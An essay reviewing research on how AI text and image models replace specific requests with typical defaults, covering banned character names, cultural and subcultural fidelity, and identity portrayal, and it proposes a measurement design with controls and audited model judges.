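Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users noticed that it often wrote rhyming poems even when they asked for verse that didn't rhyme. This was a clear steerability failure, because the request ruled out rhyme, the rhymes were easy to hear, and ChatGPT's prose showed that it could write without rhyming. The evidence was mostly anecdotal, though, so it's hard to say how often this happened or which stage of training caused it.

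Today's leading chatbots write free verse when asked. Developers have added a lot of post-training since 2022, so if post-training inevitably made models less responsive to explicit requests, chatbots should have become worse at this. The effect more likely depends on what the training contains. Unwanted rhyme is also easy to fix, because users and raters can tell at once when a model has ignored the request.

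### What replaces a banned name

Language models are fond of certain names for fictional characters, such as Elara and Elias. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models and tried several ways of getting other names. Their main measure is the probability that two characters picked at random have the same name,

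Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where cᵢ is the number of characters with name i and N is the total number of characters. With no special instructions, this averaged 7.3 percent.

Unlike the metaphors, the names can be roughly compared with human choices. Leo was the most common name in the models' French stories and in the French birth records, but it accounted for 16.6 percent of the characters and only 0.7 percent of the births. That difference is very large, even though novelists don't choose names the way parents do. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite work by Sil Hamilton and David Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to put a man called Elias in a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

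Telling the models to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect. But giving each model a list of its 20 most common names and forbidding them nearly eliminated those names, so the models could follow an explicit instruction against a strong default.

But new favorites took their place. Gemma started using Hemlock, and a version of Gemma that other researchers had already trained to avoid overused phrases switched to Fitzwilliam. Llama 3.3 had rarely named its characters at all, but when given the list, it named 78 of them Zorvath. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, since squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another. They say such lists displace the repetition without removing it. That is a little harsh, because when their figures for old and new favorites are added up, the chance of two characters sharing a name fell from 7.3 to about 1.6 percent.

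The new names were also less realistic. The share of characters with a name found in official records fell from 52 to 20 percent in English and from 43 to 9 percent in German. The researchers had asked only for different names, and they got them. But a user who bans Elara from a story about a German village probably wants a German name, and is now less likely to get one.

When a user bans one default, the model fills the gap with the next one. This suggests how default collapse could cause substitution even in a model that follows instructions perfectly. A request for an 1870s fashion column states the decade but leaves the fabrics to the model. If post-training has narrowed how models fill in what users leave open, the model can follow every word of the request and still leave out nainsook. A narrow default doesn't fully explain the snowy beach, because the user did mention the snow.

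Mozo Quesada and colleagues' method keeps track of names across stories. The model writes a story with placeholders, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each, as in verbalized sampling. In the strictest version, a program chooses the most probable set in which no name has been used too often in earlier stories. This reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.4 percent and kept the share of real names much closer to normal, at 44 percent in English and 42 percent in German. It uses about 3.3 times as many tokens as asking for a story directly. Most of the improvement came from the placeholders and the five proposals, which alone reduced the chance to 0.8 percent. In a small blind test, readers who had a preference found these names more natural than the usual ones in 6 of 8 comparisons, too few to rule out luck. The program checks only how often a name has appeared, so it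 would accept Fitzwilliam for a German farmer if the name hadn't been used too often.

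## Who can judge whether an answer about a subculture is faithful?

An answer about a living subculture is harder to check than a German farmer's name, which anyone can compare with birth records, or an 1870s fashion column, which historians can compare with magazines from the time. Often only the members know what sets the group apart, and they may never have written it down.

Members are also rare among the people who rate outputs. Suppose that 2 percent of raters belong to a small music scene and always pick the faithful description of its clothes, while the other 98 percent pick a generic punk outfit 60 percent of the time. The generic outfit wins 58.8 percent of the comparisons, so a reward model fitted to them would score it 0.36 higher, compared with 0.41 higher without the members' votes. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how little the members' knowledge affects the result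 when developers pool everyone's votes.

### Black grillz and a hijab

*Grillz on a hijabi* (Solyst, Fong and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-day fashion workshop for five Black Muslim girls aged 14 to 18 in the northwestern United States. The girls invented styles and made images of them, mostly with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One 17-year-old wanted an image of a woman wearing a hijab, streetwear and black grillz (decorative tooth covers).

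ChatGPT often gave the woman dark makeup or black lipstick instead. The distinguishing detail was black teeth, and the typical neighbor was presumably a more familiar dark look with the black on the lips. The girl who wrote the request noticed. She also objected that people in her culture would hardly ever wear dark makeup, but when she asked for no makeup, the model replaced the whole face with a masculine-looking one. After several rewordings, including "black teeth", she got a picture that delighted her. (Its published caption calls the grillz purple, so it may not have matched the original request exactly.)

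Since rewording helped, the model evidently had most of the ability it needed. As with the snowy beach, the request named the missing detail.

Other mistakes were more like the missing nainsook. A 14-year-old in the group noticed that one picture showed a hijab with bangs, although a hijab is supposed to cover the hair. A rater who didn't know that rule would see a hijab and approve the picture. Another girl asked for "Juminocore", a retro style inspired by Japan that is popular on TikTok and Pinterest. The pictures she got were vaguely Japanese but had the wrong content, which very few raters could have caught.

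Five girls and a handful of examples are too few to show how often this happens. Some of the complaints also seem a little unfair. One girl had just invented the style "Fruitcore Scholar", so the model's literal fruit was a reasonable guess.

### What members notice

For *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) held workshops where 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka discussed generated pictures of their own cultures. Some mistakes were easy to check, such as the wrong shape for the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure. Recognizing others depended on knowing how people behave. One picture combined real things in the wrong way. It showed women at the Press Club in Pakistan wearing jewelry and looking as if they were at a picnic, but a participant said that women go there to protest.

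Members' knowledge also goes out of date. A participant from India said that women in Punjabi villages used to cover their heads but no longer do. A picture with covered heads would have been faithful two generations ago, and an outsider relying on an old book might still approve it.

Some participants could tell that a picture was wrong but couldn't explain why beyond saying "there's a vibe", and that kind of knowledge is hard to put on a checklist.

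### Talk about a group and talk by its members

Models could in principle learn from text what members know. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) argues that one popular way of collecting this knowledge can't work. Researchers search the web and social media for statements about what people in a group believe or do, then use these statements to train or test models.

The argument depends on a distinction from linguistics between how members of a group behave and what people believe about the group. A person who calls a fizzy drink "pop" gives evidence of coming from the American Midwest, usually without thinking about it. The observation that Midwesterners say "pop" is a belief *about* the group, and outsiders can hold it too. Datasets built by searching for statements about groups collect such beliefs, so they describe how the writers see a group and omit any habit that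 nobody remarks on. A belief can also persist after the facts behind it have changed. The popular image of Pittsburghers as unpretentious and sports-loving goes back to the city's industrial working class, but many residents now work in health care or higher education.

A model trained on such a dataset would learn a group's best-known markers rather than how its members act or speak, and a benchmark built the same way would give it a high score for that. Many benchmarks are also too coarse to cover a subculture. Of 57 papers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed, 36 percent used nationality as a proxy for culture.

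They conclude that this kind of work can capture only stereotypes, though they grant that stereotypes can be useful because they come from real habits. This seems about right for these datasets, but it is less convincing for language models in general, because their pretraining data includes much that members of a subculture wrote themselves.

However, that text is rarely labeled with its author's identity. A passage that mentions "a blind person" may well be by someone who can see, so a model asked to speak as a blind person may imitate outsiders. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, with 3,200 people and 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability. People with each identity answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered while imitating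 them. Four models then answered in the same roles, giving 100 responses for each identity and question.

One question was what it is like to have the identity in American society today. The researchers used six measures to test whether each model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the imitations, which made 24 comparisons per identity. Three identities stood out, with the models significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, with 48 comparisons per identity, the counts were 15 for White people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for non-binary people. The effect disappeared when the task was judging whether a message was toxic. The measures overlap, so 23 out of 24 is much weaker evidence than 23 separate experiments would be.

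The result for White people fits the explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race, so text that mentions it often comes from others.

When GPT-4 was asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, its response mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border properly. A person with impaired vision has no particular reason to bring up eyesight when giving an opinion on immigration, so the response is closer to caricaturing the identity than to leaving it out.

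The models also flattened the groups, giving less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. On a five-point scale, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three points across 100 answers. When prompted to speak as non-binary people, models often wrote that others ignored their pronouns, but they left out complications such as using both "he" and "they", as one real participant did. Making GPT-4's sampling more random did not fix this. Even when its text became incoherent, its answers were less varied in meaning than people's.

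Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often moved the models' answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. So the models had probably learned something about how group members talk, but the label led them to give the outsiders' version instead.

All four models date from 2023 or earlier. The researchers expect the problem to last as long as models learn from online text that isn't labeled with who wrote it. But current models could have improved a lot, as they have at historical writing.

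### When members disagree

Asking members doesn't always settle whether an answer is faithful. In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) had people rate pictures of 300 things from their own countries, such as dishes, hats and festivals. Three people rated each item for each of three image models. When asked how likely it was that a picture showed the named thing, they gave the best model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, an average of only 2.5 out of 5. The models are old now, but we can still learn about the raters from their ratings.

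One item was banku, a Ghanaian dumpling. When the prompt gave only the name, the model drew a bank, and when the prompt added the country, it drew a man. When the prompt also explained that banku is a type of dumpling, the model drew a dumpling, and automated scores for the image tended to be too high. A Ghanaian saw that it was a generic dumpling, the typical neighbor of banku.

In other cases the raters contradicted each other. One Chinese rater gave a picture of Shanghai's Yangpu Bridge 1 out of 5 and said the tower looked European. Another gave it 5 and called the scene very typical of modern bridges in China. Both could be right, since the picture could show a typical modern Chinese bridge that doesn't look like the Yangpu Bridge.

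The prompt "Hardangerbunad", a traditional Norwegian costume, produced a landscape of mountains and fjords. Two Norwegians agreed that the picture contained no costume, but when asked how likely the thing in the picture was to be found in Norway, one gave it 1 and the other gave it 5. The researchers attribute such cases to raters using the scale inconsistently. But the 5 also fits the question as worded, because fjords are found in Norway. With a question like this, a substituted image can score well even when every rater is an insider.

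Sharing a nationality is also a weak form of membership, since a Norwegian who has never worn a bunad may know little more about it than a foreigner does. The image model FLUX.1 averaged 2.97 for things from North America, but it did no better for Europe (2.26) than for Africa (2.27), which doesn't fit a simple pattern of neglected regions scoring lower.

Another approach is to let a group settle its disagreements first and then give a single judgment. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes doing this with three disability organizations. Each one collected 400 photographs showing how its members wanted others to see them, and a representative rated generated pictures from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained a small model, Phi-4-Multimodal, on each representative's ratings.

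The table shows how well different scores matched the representatives' ratings of new pictures. The measure is Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship.

| Scoring method | Blind and low-vision people, Kenya | People of short stature, Kenya | Little people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (match between picture and text) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 (general human preferences) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
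| LLaVAScore (a model's rating of the match) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4 trained on the group's ratings | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Ignoring ties, a score with a τ of 0.02 puts two pictures in the same order as the representative 51 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while one with a τ of 0.50 does so 75 percent of the time. General preferences were therefore almost useless for judging pictures of people of short stature in Kenya, and about 300 ratings from an insider helped considerably. The advantage over LLaVAScore is less certain, because it was not statistically significant for any group after correction for multiple tests.

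Relying on one representative hides disagreement without removing it, and even one person's judgments vary. When the representative of the Kenyan blindness organization rated pictures again, the new ratings had an agreement of 0.54 with the earlier ones, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The organizations also judged images by the effect they wanted them to have, which is separate from fidelity. The Kenyan blindness organization wanted pictures of blind students in education and careers, to counter the belief that educating them is pointless. That is a good reason to prefer such pictures, but a user who asks for an ordinary day in a blind person's life might need a different one. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) likewise includes members' preferences in its standard of what is appropriate. Members can be the best judges both of which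 images are faithful and of which are desirable, and still choose different images for each.

### Dialects, personal style and fandoms

Dialect words are easier to test because they often have a standard equivalent to compare results against. *DialectGen* (2025) tested 17 image and video models on prompts in several dialects of English. In the worst cases, performance fell by 38.63 percent for image models and 48.17 percent for video models. The failure also happens earlier than in the hijab example, because a model can't weigh a word against anything if it can't interpret the word.

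An individual's writing style can be compared with the person's other writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested whether models could write from a summary in an ordinary writer's style after seeing a few samples. Across more than 400 writers, the models partly succeeded with news and email but struggled with blogs and forums. This is discouraging for subcultures, whose members probably talk more on forums than in news articles. Writing samples evidently don't guarantee a faithful imitation, at least when a model sees them only in its prompt.

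None of these experiments measures fidelity to a music scene or a fandom, and the evidence on regional crafts is thin. *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026) mentions the concern that mostly Western training data marginalizes less represented genres, but does not measure this. Rege and colleagues include some pottery and embroidery. They show that DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model, drew things that didn't even resemble pottery when asked for a jebena from Ethiopia.

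Fandoms would be a good place to look next. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that about half of the fiction requests in a collection of real chatbot conversations were for fan fiction, and called this a likely underestimate. Fans tend to know their source material in great detail, so many could spot a substitution.

### Erasure or stereotype?

People who study these failures also disagree about whether a model should try to reproduce a small group's details at all. One worry is that leaving those details out erases the group. If every request for a small scene's clothes returns a generic punk outfit, people who learn about the scene from generated pictures will never see what its members wear. Later models trained on those pictures could learn even less about it. A generic answer also usually resembles the majority, so it isn't neutral. The girls in the fashion workshop found that ChatGPT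 drew light-skinned models by default, sometimes even when they asked for a hijab.

But demanding signs of membership may produce stereotypes. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to speak as a Black woman, it wrote openings such as "Hey girl!", and Llama-2 produced "That's cray, hunty!" A participant in one of Qadri and colleagues' workshops complained that every man in the pictures of Pakistan had a beard. Zhou and colleagues point out that people may want software to understand their dialect without speaking it, citing a survey of German dialect speakers by Verena Blaschke and others. On this view, imitating a group's voice implies a membership the model doesn't have, and a plain answer can be more respectful.

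Defenders of fidelity can reply that a faithful answer would use a marker like "hunty" about as often as members of the subculture do, which may be hardly ever. They can also distinguish users who ask for a story in a dialect from those who only write to a chatbot in it. The latter haven't asked for a reply in dialect, so a plain one doesn't replace anything they requested. This seems to resolve a good part of the disagreement.

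A model trained mainly on outsiders' descriptions of a group can't distinguish which markers members really use, so asking for more detail may only produce more stereotypes. The same words can also be friendly or cruel. Zhou and colleagues describe research by Elaine Chun on Asian American high school students, who used a "foreign speaker" style both to accommodate immigrant parents and to mock their classmates. A model could respond that it lacks enough information about the group, which would protect the group from a bad imitation without misleading the user.

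Members of a subculture also disagree about what is faithful. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant wanted women in a bazaar to wear traditional clothes, because that is what one sees there, and added that a crop top "is very me". Another replied that one picture in four could show a modern woman. Both wanted faithful pictures, but the first was thinking of what is usual in a bazaar and the second of the range of women in Pakistan. They would have much less to disagree about if the request specified the woman's clothes.

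One simple way to help decide between the two sides is to compare how often members use a marker with how often models use it when imitating them. Llama-2 began most of its answers as a Black woman with "Oh, girl". If few Black women begin their answers that way, the stereotype charge is correct for that output. It would also help to know whether members prefer a detailed answer or a plain one when a user has explicitly requested their group's voice. If most still chose the plain answer, the argument from respect would be much stronger.

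A third question is whether learning from members' own words makes models more accurate or only more exaggerated. The experiment with names gives some reason for optimism, but it covered only Black and White Americans. The erasure argument depends on whether generated versions of a small group displace what its members make and write. That is harder to measure, and none of these studies measured it.

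## How to measure fidelity to a specific request

Comparing how often models and members of a group use an expression tests only for stereotypes. A broader test could measure how often a model replaces a specific request with a more typical one, and help explain why. None of the experiments described so far has all the parts of such a test, though most already exist.

### The basic test

The test starts with variants whose distinguishing details are documented. For the 1870s fashion column, a historian could read twenty real columns, list the fabrics, trimmings and sleeves they name, and record the share of columns that mention each one. The list has to come from real columns because the request doesn't name details such as nainsook, a light cotton fabric. *CulturalFrames* (2025) compares automated scores for images with human ratings. One score, TIFA, agreed less well with the human ratings,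 possibly because it checks only what the prompt states.

Each request also has a relaxed twin, a prompt that asks for the typical neighbor, like Kang and Zwicker's prompt for a tropical beach. The twin of the 1870s request could be "a Victorian fashion column". The model answers the two prompts separately, with the same settings.

Researchers then score how many of the distinguishing details each output has, and how close it is to the outputs for the twin. Counting details isn't enough, because an output can lack them without being typical. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, make a similar distinction when they ask models about altered pictures. They sort the answers into correct, biased (what is usually true of such things) and other. For generated outputs, the categories could be:

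- Faithful: the output has about as many of the listed details as real examples do.
- Typical neighbor: it has fewer, and a judge can't pick it out from a set of outputs for the twin.
- Other failure: everything else, including outputs that tell the user what is missing.

Caricature needs its own score, since a column stuffed with nainsook would do very well on a count of details. One possible measure is the average, over all the listed details, of

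max(0, share of outputs with the detail − share of real examples with it)

If 90 percent of a model's stories use "thee" and only 10 percent of real ones do, "thee" adds 0.8 to the score. *Culture in Action* (2025) applies a similar method to pictures of social activities. It scores alignment with the culture, hallucination and exaggeration separately, and its scores matched human judgments most closely when it combined all three.

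### Three controls

The basic test shows how often a model substitutes. Three controls help explain why.

In a recognition test, the model picks the text or picture that fits the request. Unlike in *Chronologic*, the wrong option should also be real, such as a column from 1851, so that spotting machine-written prose doesn't help. A model that guesses will be right half the time, so it should have to get five out of five choices right, which happens by luck only once in 32 attempts. For image models that can't answer questions, researchers can add noise to a real picture of a snowy beach and check whether the model removes the noise more accurately when the prompt mentions snow.

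Another control spells out the details instead of naming the variant. The request for an 1870s column becomes a request for a column that mentions blue pique, a gored skirt, white linen braid and nainsook. *DefaultShift* (2026) provides some evidence that this kind of wording matters. It measures how far sped-up versions of image models drift from the originals in details that the prompt leaves open. Naming the color in the prompt greatly reduced color drift.

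The last control is to give the same request to the base model, if the developer has released it. A base model only continues text, so a fair comparison would present the request as the beginning of a document, such as a magazine's title, date and column heading.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers test a model on 200 requests, each for a different variant, and get 110 faithful outputs, 60 typical neighbors and 30 other failures. The substitution rate is 60 / 200, or 30 percent, and its 95 percent interval is

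0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.30 ± 0.06

or 24 to 36 percent. Ten outputs for each of 20 requests would also make 200, but they would tell us much less, because outputs for the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the interval would be about 15 to 45 percent.

The model passes the recognition test for 45 of the 60 requests that it replaced with a more typical one. When the researchers spell out the details for those 45, it succeeds on 30.

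For the 15 requests where the model failed the recognition test, it probably never learned enough about the variant. It needs better training data or a way to look things up.

For the 30 requests where the model passed the test and succeeded with the details spelled out, it knows the details and can produce them, but the variant's name alone didn't elicit them. Any of the four views could explain this, so testing the base model is most useful for these requests. If the base model answered 20 of the 30 faithfully, post-training would be the likely cause. If it answered only two or three faithfully, the preference for the typical neighbor probably came from pretraining.

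The other 15 are harder to interpret because the model recognized the variant but failed even with the details spelled out. It may be unable to produce the variant, or its default may be strong enough to override explicit wording. Taking more samples would help, because even one good output in fifty suggests that the model has some ability.

The researchers should run the controls on the 110 faithful cases too. The model passed the recognition control on 45 of 60 requests, or 75 percent. If it also passed on about 75 percent of the requests it answered faithfully, failing to recognize a variant would not explain why it substituted.

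The table shows what each view predicts, along with an extra check that would help to test it.

| View | Recognition | Details spelled out | Base model | Extra check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common patterns crowd out rare ones | Fails mostly on the rarest variants | Helps, since more of the prompt is unusual | Substitutes about as often | Substitution increases with how much more common the neighbor is in the training data |
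| Preference training rewards the typical answer | Usually passes | Helps most with details that raters can see | Substitutes less | Substitution increases during preference training |
| The usual reading is often right | Passes | Nearly always succeeds | No clear prediction | One extra clue changes the output |
| Substitution is a specification failure | Passes | Succeeds if training rewarded such details | Sometimes produces the variant | The reward model scores the typical output at least as high |

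The predictions for preference training and specification failure are similar because biased raters are one way for a reward to go wrong. The reward model's scores are the best way to tell them apart, but companies rarely publish their reward models. A real model will probably show a mixture of these patterns, and 60 substitutions are few to divide among four explanations. For example, the 30 that succeeded with the details spelled out are half of the total, with a 95 percent interval of 37 to 63 percent.

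### Why judging is the weak point

Someone has to check each output for each detail. With 200 requests, their twins and the controls, that means thousands of checks, so researchers will want to use a model. But a model used as a judge has been trained on much the same data as the generator and may share its bias toward the typical.

*TempViz* shows how large the problem can be. It has 7,940 prompts that combine a subject with a time, such as a month-old alpaca or a map of Europe in 1938. Two people looked at 500 pictures from five image models and judged separately whether the subject was there and whether the picture fit the time. The models usually got the subject right, except with artworks, but no model got the time right in more than 75 percent of pictures in any category. FLUX.1 had the fewest visible errors, but its pictures fit the time in only 38 percent of cases, compared with 46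 percent for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The researchers then tried to automate the judging, and the best judge, GPT-5, reached an F1 score of 72 percent, compared with 48 percent for random guessing. (F1 combines how many of a judge's verdicts are correct with how many of the true cases it finds.) GPT-5 was wrong most often about the ages of animals, which people had found fairly easy to judge. The human verdicts on time were consistent, with an agreement of at least 0.91 out of 1 in every category, but they came from only two people, neither of whom was an expert on buildings or art.

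Similarity scores did worse. CLIPScore turns the picture and the prompt into lists of numbers and measures how closely they match. Its correlation with the human verdicts on time was practically zero (−0.03). A tropical beach matches most of "a snowy beach with waves", so a single score for the whole prompt can be high even without the snow. Scoring the picture against both the request and its relaxed twin and using the difference may help, because CLIP was designed for comparing captions, but this would work only for details that CLIP can detect.

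### Counting legs

Researchers have studied judges' expectations most directly with altered pictures. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of 91 animals and asked five vision-language models to count the legs. The models were right 2.12 percent of the time, though they had correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures. Across seven kinds of altered picture, including logos, flags and chessboards, they were right 17 percent of the time and gave the expected wrong answer 76 percent of the time.

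Gemini 2.0 Flash made a related error when generating the pictures. When asked for an Audi with five circles in its logo, it often drew the usual four. If a generator does draw five, a judge with the same bias may count four and wrongly record a substitution.

A judge who shares the model's expectations can also miss substitutions. For example, a judge with only a vague idea of Victorian fashion may accept the graceful sleeve as faithful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found both kinds of mistake in text. Model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they agreed with, and underrated models more accurate than themselves. A biased judge can make the measured substitution rate too high or too low.

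Newer models do better, but they are still far behind people. In *CounterCount* (2026), Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on pictures such as a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6 percent accuracy on ordinary pictures and 49.5 percent on altered ones. People scored 97.5 percent on the altered pictures. In 77 percent of their mistakes on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. They overlooked missing parts much more often than extra ones, so they may be especially poor judges of variants that lack something, such as a street with no cars.

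In *CounterCount*, telling the models that some pictures were altered raised their accuracy by only 4.3 points, and letting four of them reason first added 3.8 points. The scoring prompt in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) includes a similar warning, that image models often default to normal objects. The *CounterCount* results suggest that this warning probably helps a little.

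The evidence is mixed for pictures too on whether larger models are more likely to give the common answer, as the overshadowing law implies. Vo and colleagues found that larger models tended to do worse in two families, while Alzahrani and colleagues found that they did better in most families.

Examples seem to help much more than warnings. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models 16 pictures of animals, along with the correct leg counts, before asking about a new one. Accuracy on altered animals rose from 4.2 to 35.8 percent for Qwen3-VL 32B and from 21.3 to 70.1 percent for Gemma-4 31B. Vo and colleagues had tried examples without success. Wang and colleagues attribute this to too few examples and too little variety in the answers. In their own examples, each answer from one to five appeared about equally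 often.

Examples only partly fix the problem. Even Gemma still got 30 percent of the altered animals wrong, and Qwen's accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 7 points. Examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs, and they didn't reliably help models count 8 to 16 plain shapes. They evidently bring out an ability the model already has but don't create one. Examples are therefore also useful in the substitution test, because a model that fails with the details spelled out but succeeds after a few examples already had the ability.

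Leg counting may also be an unusually hard case. In *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues gave three small models pictures of objects with altered colors or sizes, such as a blue strawberry. When the question was about "this" strawberry, the models were right more than 80 percent of the time. Snow on a beach is closer to a changed color than to a fifth leg, so a judge should find it easier to see than an extra leg. The result also suggests that wording matters, and that questions should be about the picture being judged.

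### Making automated judges more reliable

A second model judge is a weaker check than it seems. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares training an image model with reinforcement learning to picking the best of several samples. In two checks on prompts about the position of objects, people put the trained model ahead by 37 and 39 points. One model judge's scores put it ahead by only 6.3 and 10.1 points, and scores from a judge in another model family put it ahead by 16.5 points both times. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of automated judge made correlated errors.

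Agreement between judges can be misleading for the same reason. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three models compared pairs of images for how strongly they expressed a value. The models agreed with one another at 0.55 out of 1, but their majority agreed with the human majority at only 0.15. The human majority rated the two images about equal in half of the 60 pairs, while the models' majority did so in only 5. Automated judging agreed with people much better, at 0.65, when the question was whether a value was present at all. It therefore seems safer to ask whether a detail is there than how well the output captures the variant.

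Explicit questions can work very well. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a model answers small questions about an image, and an ordinary program works out whether the image passes. Its verdicts matched people's on 348 of 365 questions, or 95.3 percent. The judge in *UniGenBench++* (2025) also checks explicit points, and it ranked ten image models almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.96. (A judge can rank models correctly and still get the substitution rate wrong, if it makes the same mistakes about all of them.)

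But small questions have to cover the right details. *TempViz* also split each prompt into at least seven questions, and the F1 score never exceeded 60 percent. Another model had written those questions from the prompt alone, and a prompt for a very old alpaca doesn't explain what an old alpaca looks like. The judge was also weaker than GPT-5, so the questions may not fully explain the low scores. Still, the result supports having an expert list the details and a model check for them one at a time. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that what they showed a judge of text mattered more than which of three judges they used, even though the judges' prices differed at least tenfold.

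A few cheap precautions would also help:

- Change the order of the options. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, found that reordering the images changed a small judge's choice on 60 percent of prompts, though a larger judge had almost no such bias.
- Run the judge without the output. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, replaced pictures with noise, and models still answered more than 95 percent of ordinary common-sense questions correctly. A question that a judge can answer without looking doesn't measure the picture.
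- Use a simpler tool where one exists. *NegT2IBench* (2026) checks for objects with a detector instead of asking a model, since models' verdicts changed with the wording of the question. The detector agreed with people slightly better than people agreed with one another.

People should then check a sample of the verdicts, which makes it possible to correct the substitution rate. Let h be the share of real substitutions that the judge catches, and f the share of other outputs that it wrongly calls substitutions. Then

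true rate = (observed rate − f) / (h − f)

In the invented example, a judge with h = 0.7 and f = 0.05 would catch 42 of the 60 substitutions and wrongly flag 7 of the other 140 outputs. The observed rate would be 49 / 200, or 24.5 percent, and the formula would recover the true rate of 30 percent, since (0.245 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 0.30. Researchers need to estimate h and f separately for each generator, because a judge may share more expectations with one generator than with another.

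They also need to repeat the check as generators improve, because a scorer that was adequate for older image models may be too unreliable for newer ones. *EPIC* (2026) describes an audit of 227 images that an older automated scorer, GenEval, had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them met the requirements, though the exact number is uncertain because GPT-5.5 is a model judge too.

### Experts, real examples and leaks

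Expert and community judges are most useful where models are weakest. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a model judge agreed with people on whether an image was relevant to its prompt but was too lenient about flaws such as unreadable text. Models also struggle with rare things. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, mentions that the developers of LongCat-Image used a text-recognition program to check rare Chinese characters because models often failed on them.

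The right judge is a historian of dress for 1870s fashion and a group member for a living group. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), for example, had people rate only images of their own country. Two or more judges should score each output separately. Researchers should also report how often the judges disagree, because a detail that members dispute shouldn't count against a model.

The reference examples should be real artifacts, such as magazine pages, museum pieces or dated photographs, because generated references can have the fault the test is meant to detect. When Wang and colleagues used Gemini to alter the number of legs on animals, only 110 of 302 pictures (36 percent) passed inspection, compared with about 90 percent of pictures with altered colors or shapes. Some of the rejected pictures were merely unclear, but image generators are evidently a poor source of pictures of unusual animals.

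One reference per variant is too few. *TempViz* typically had a single photograph of each species, which couldn't show the animal at every age. With twenty real columns, researchers can also hide a few among the model's outputs for the judge to score. If the real columns average only six of the ten listed details, six is the standard for a faithful output. The judge has made an error if it marks a real column as a typical neighbor.

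Publishing the test also risks putting its requests and lists of details into training data. A model could then learn to mention nainsook in an 1871 column without improving on the thousands of variants outside the test. Training on similar items can have the same effect. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training two small models to count legs on simple drawings of animals. Their accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from zero to between 22 and 35 percent, but they improved less, and less consistently, on other altered objects.

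Researchers can guard against this by keeping some variants private and adding new ones each time they run the test, preferably from archives that aren't online. If a model does much better on the published variants than on equally rare private ones, its published score is too high. The private variants must also stay out of the judge's training data, and sending them to a company's model for scoring may expose them.
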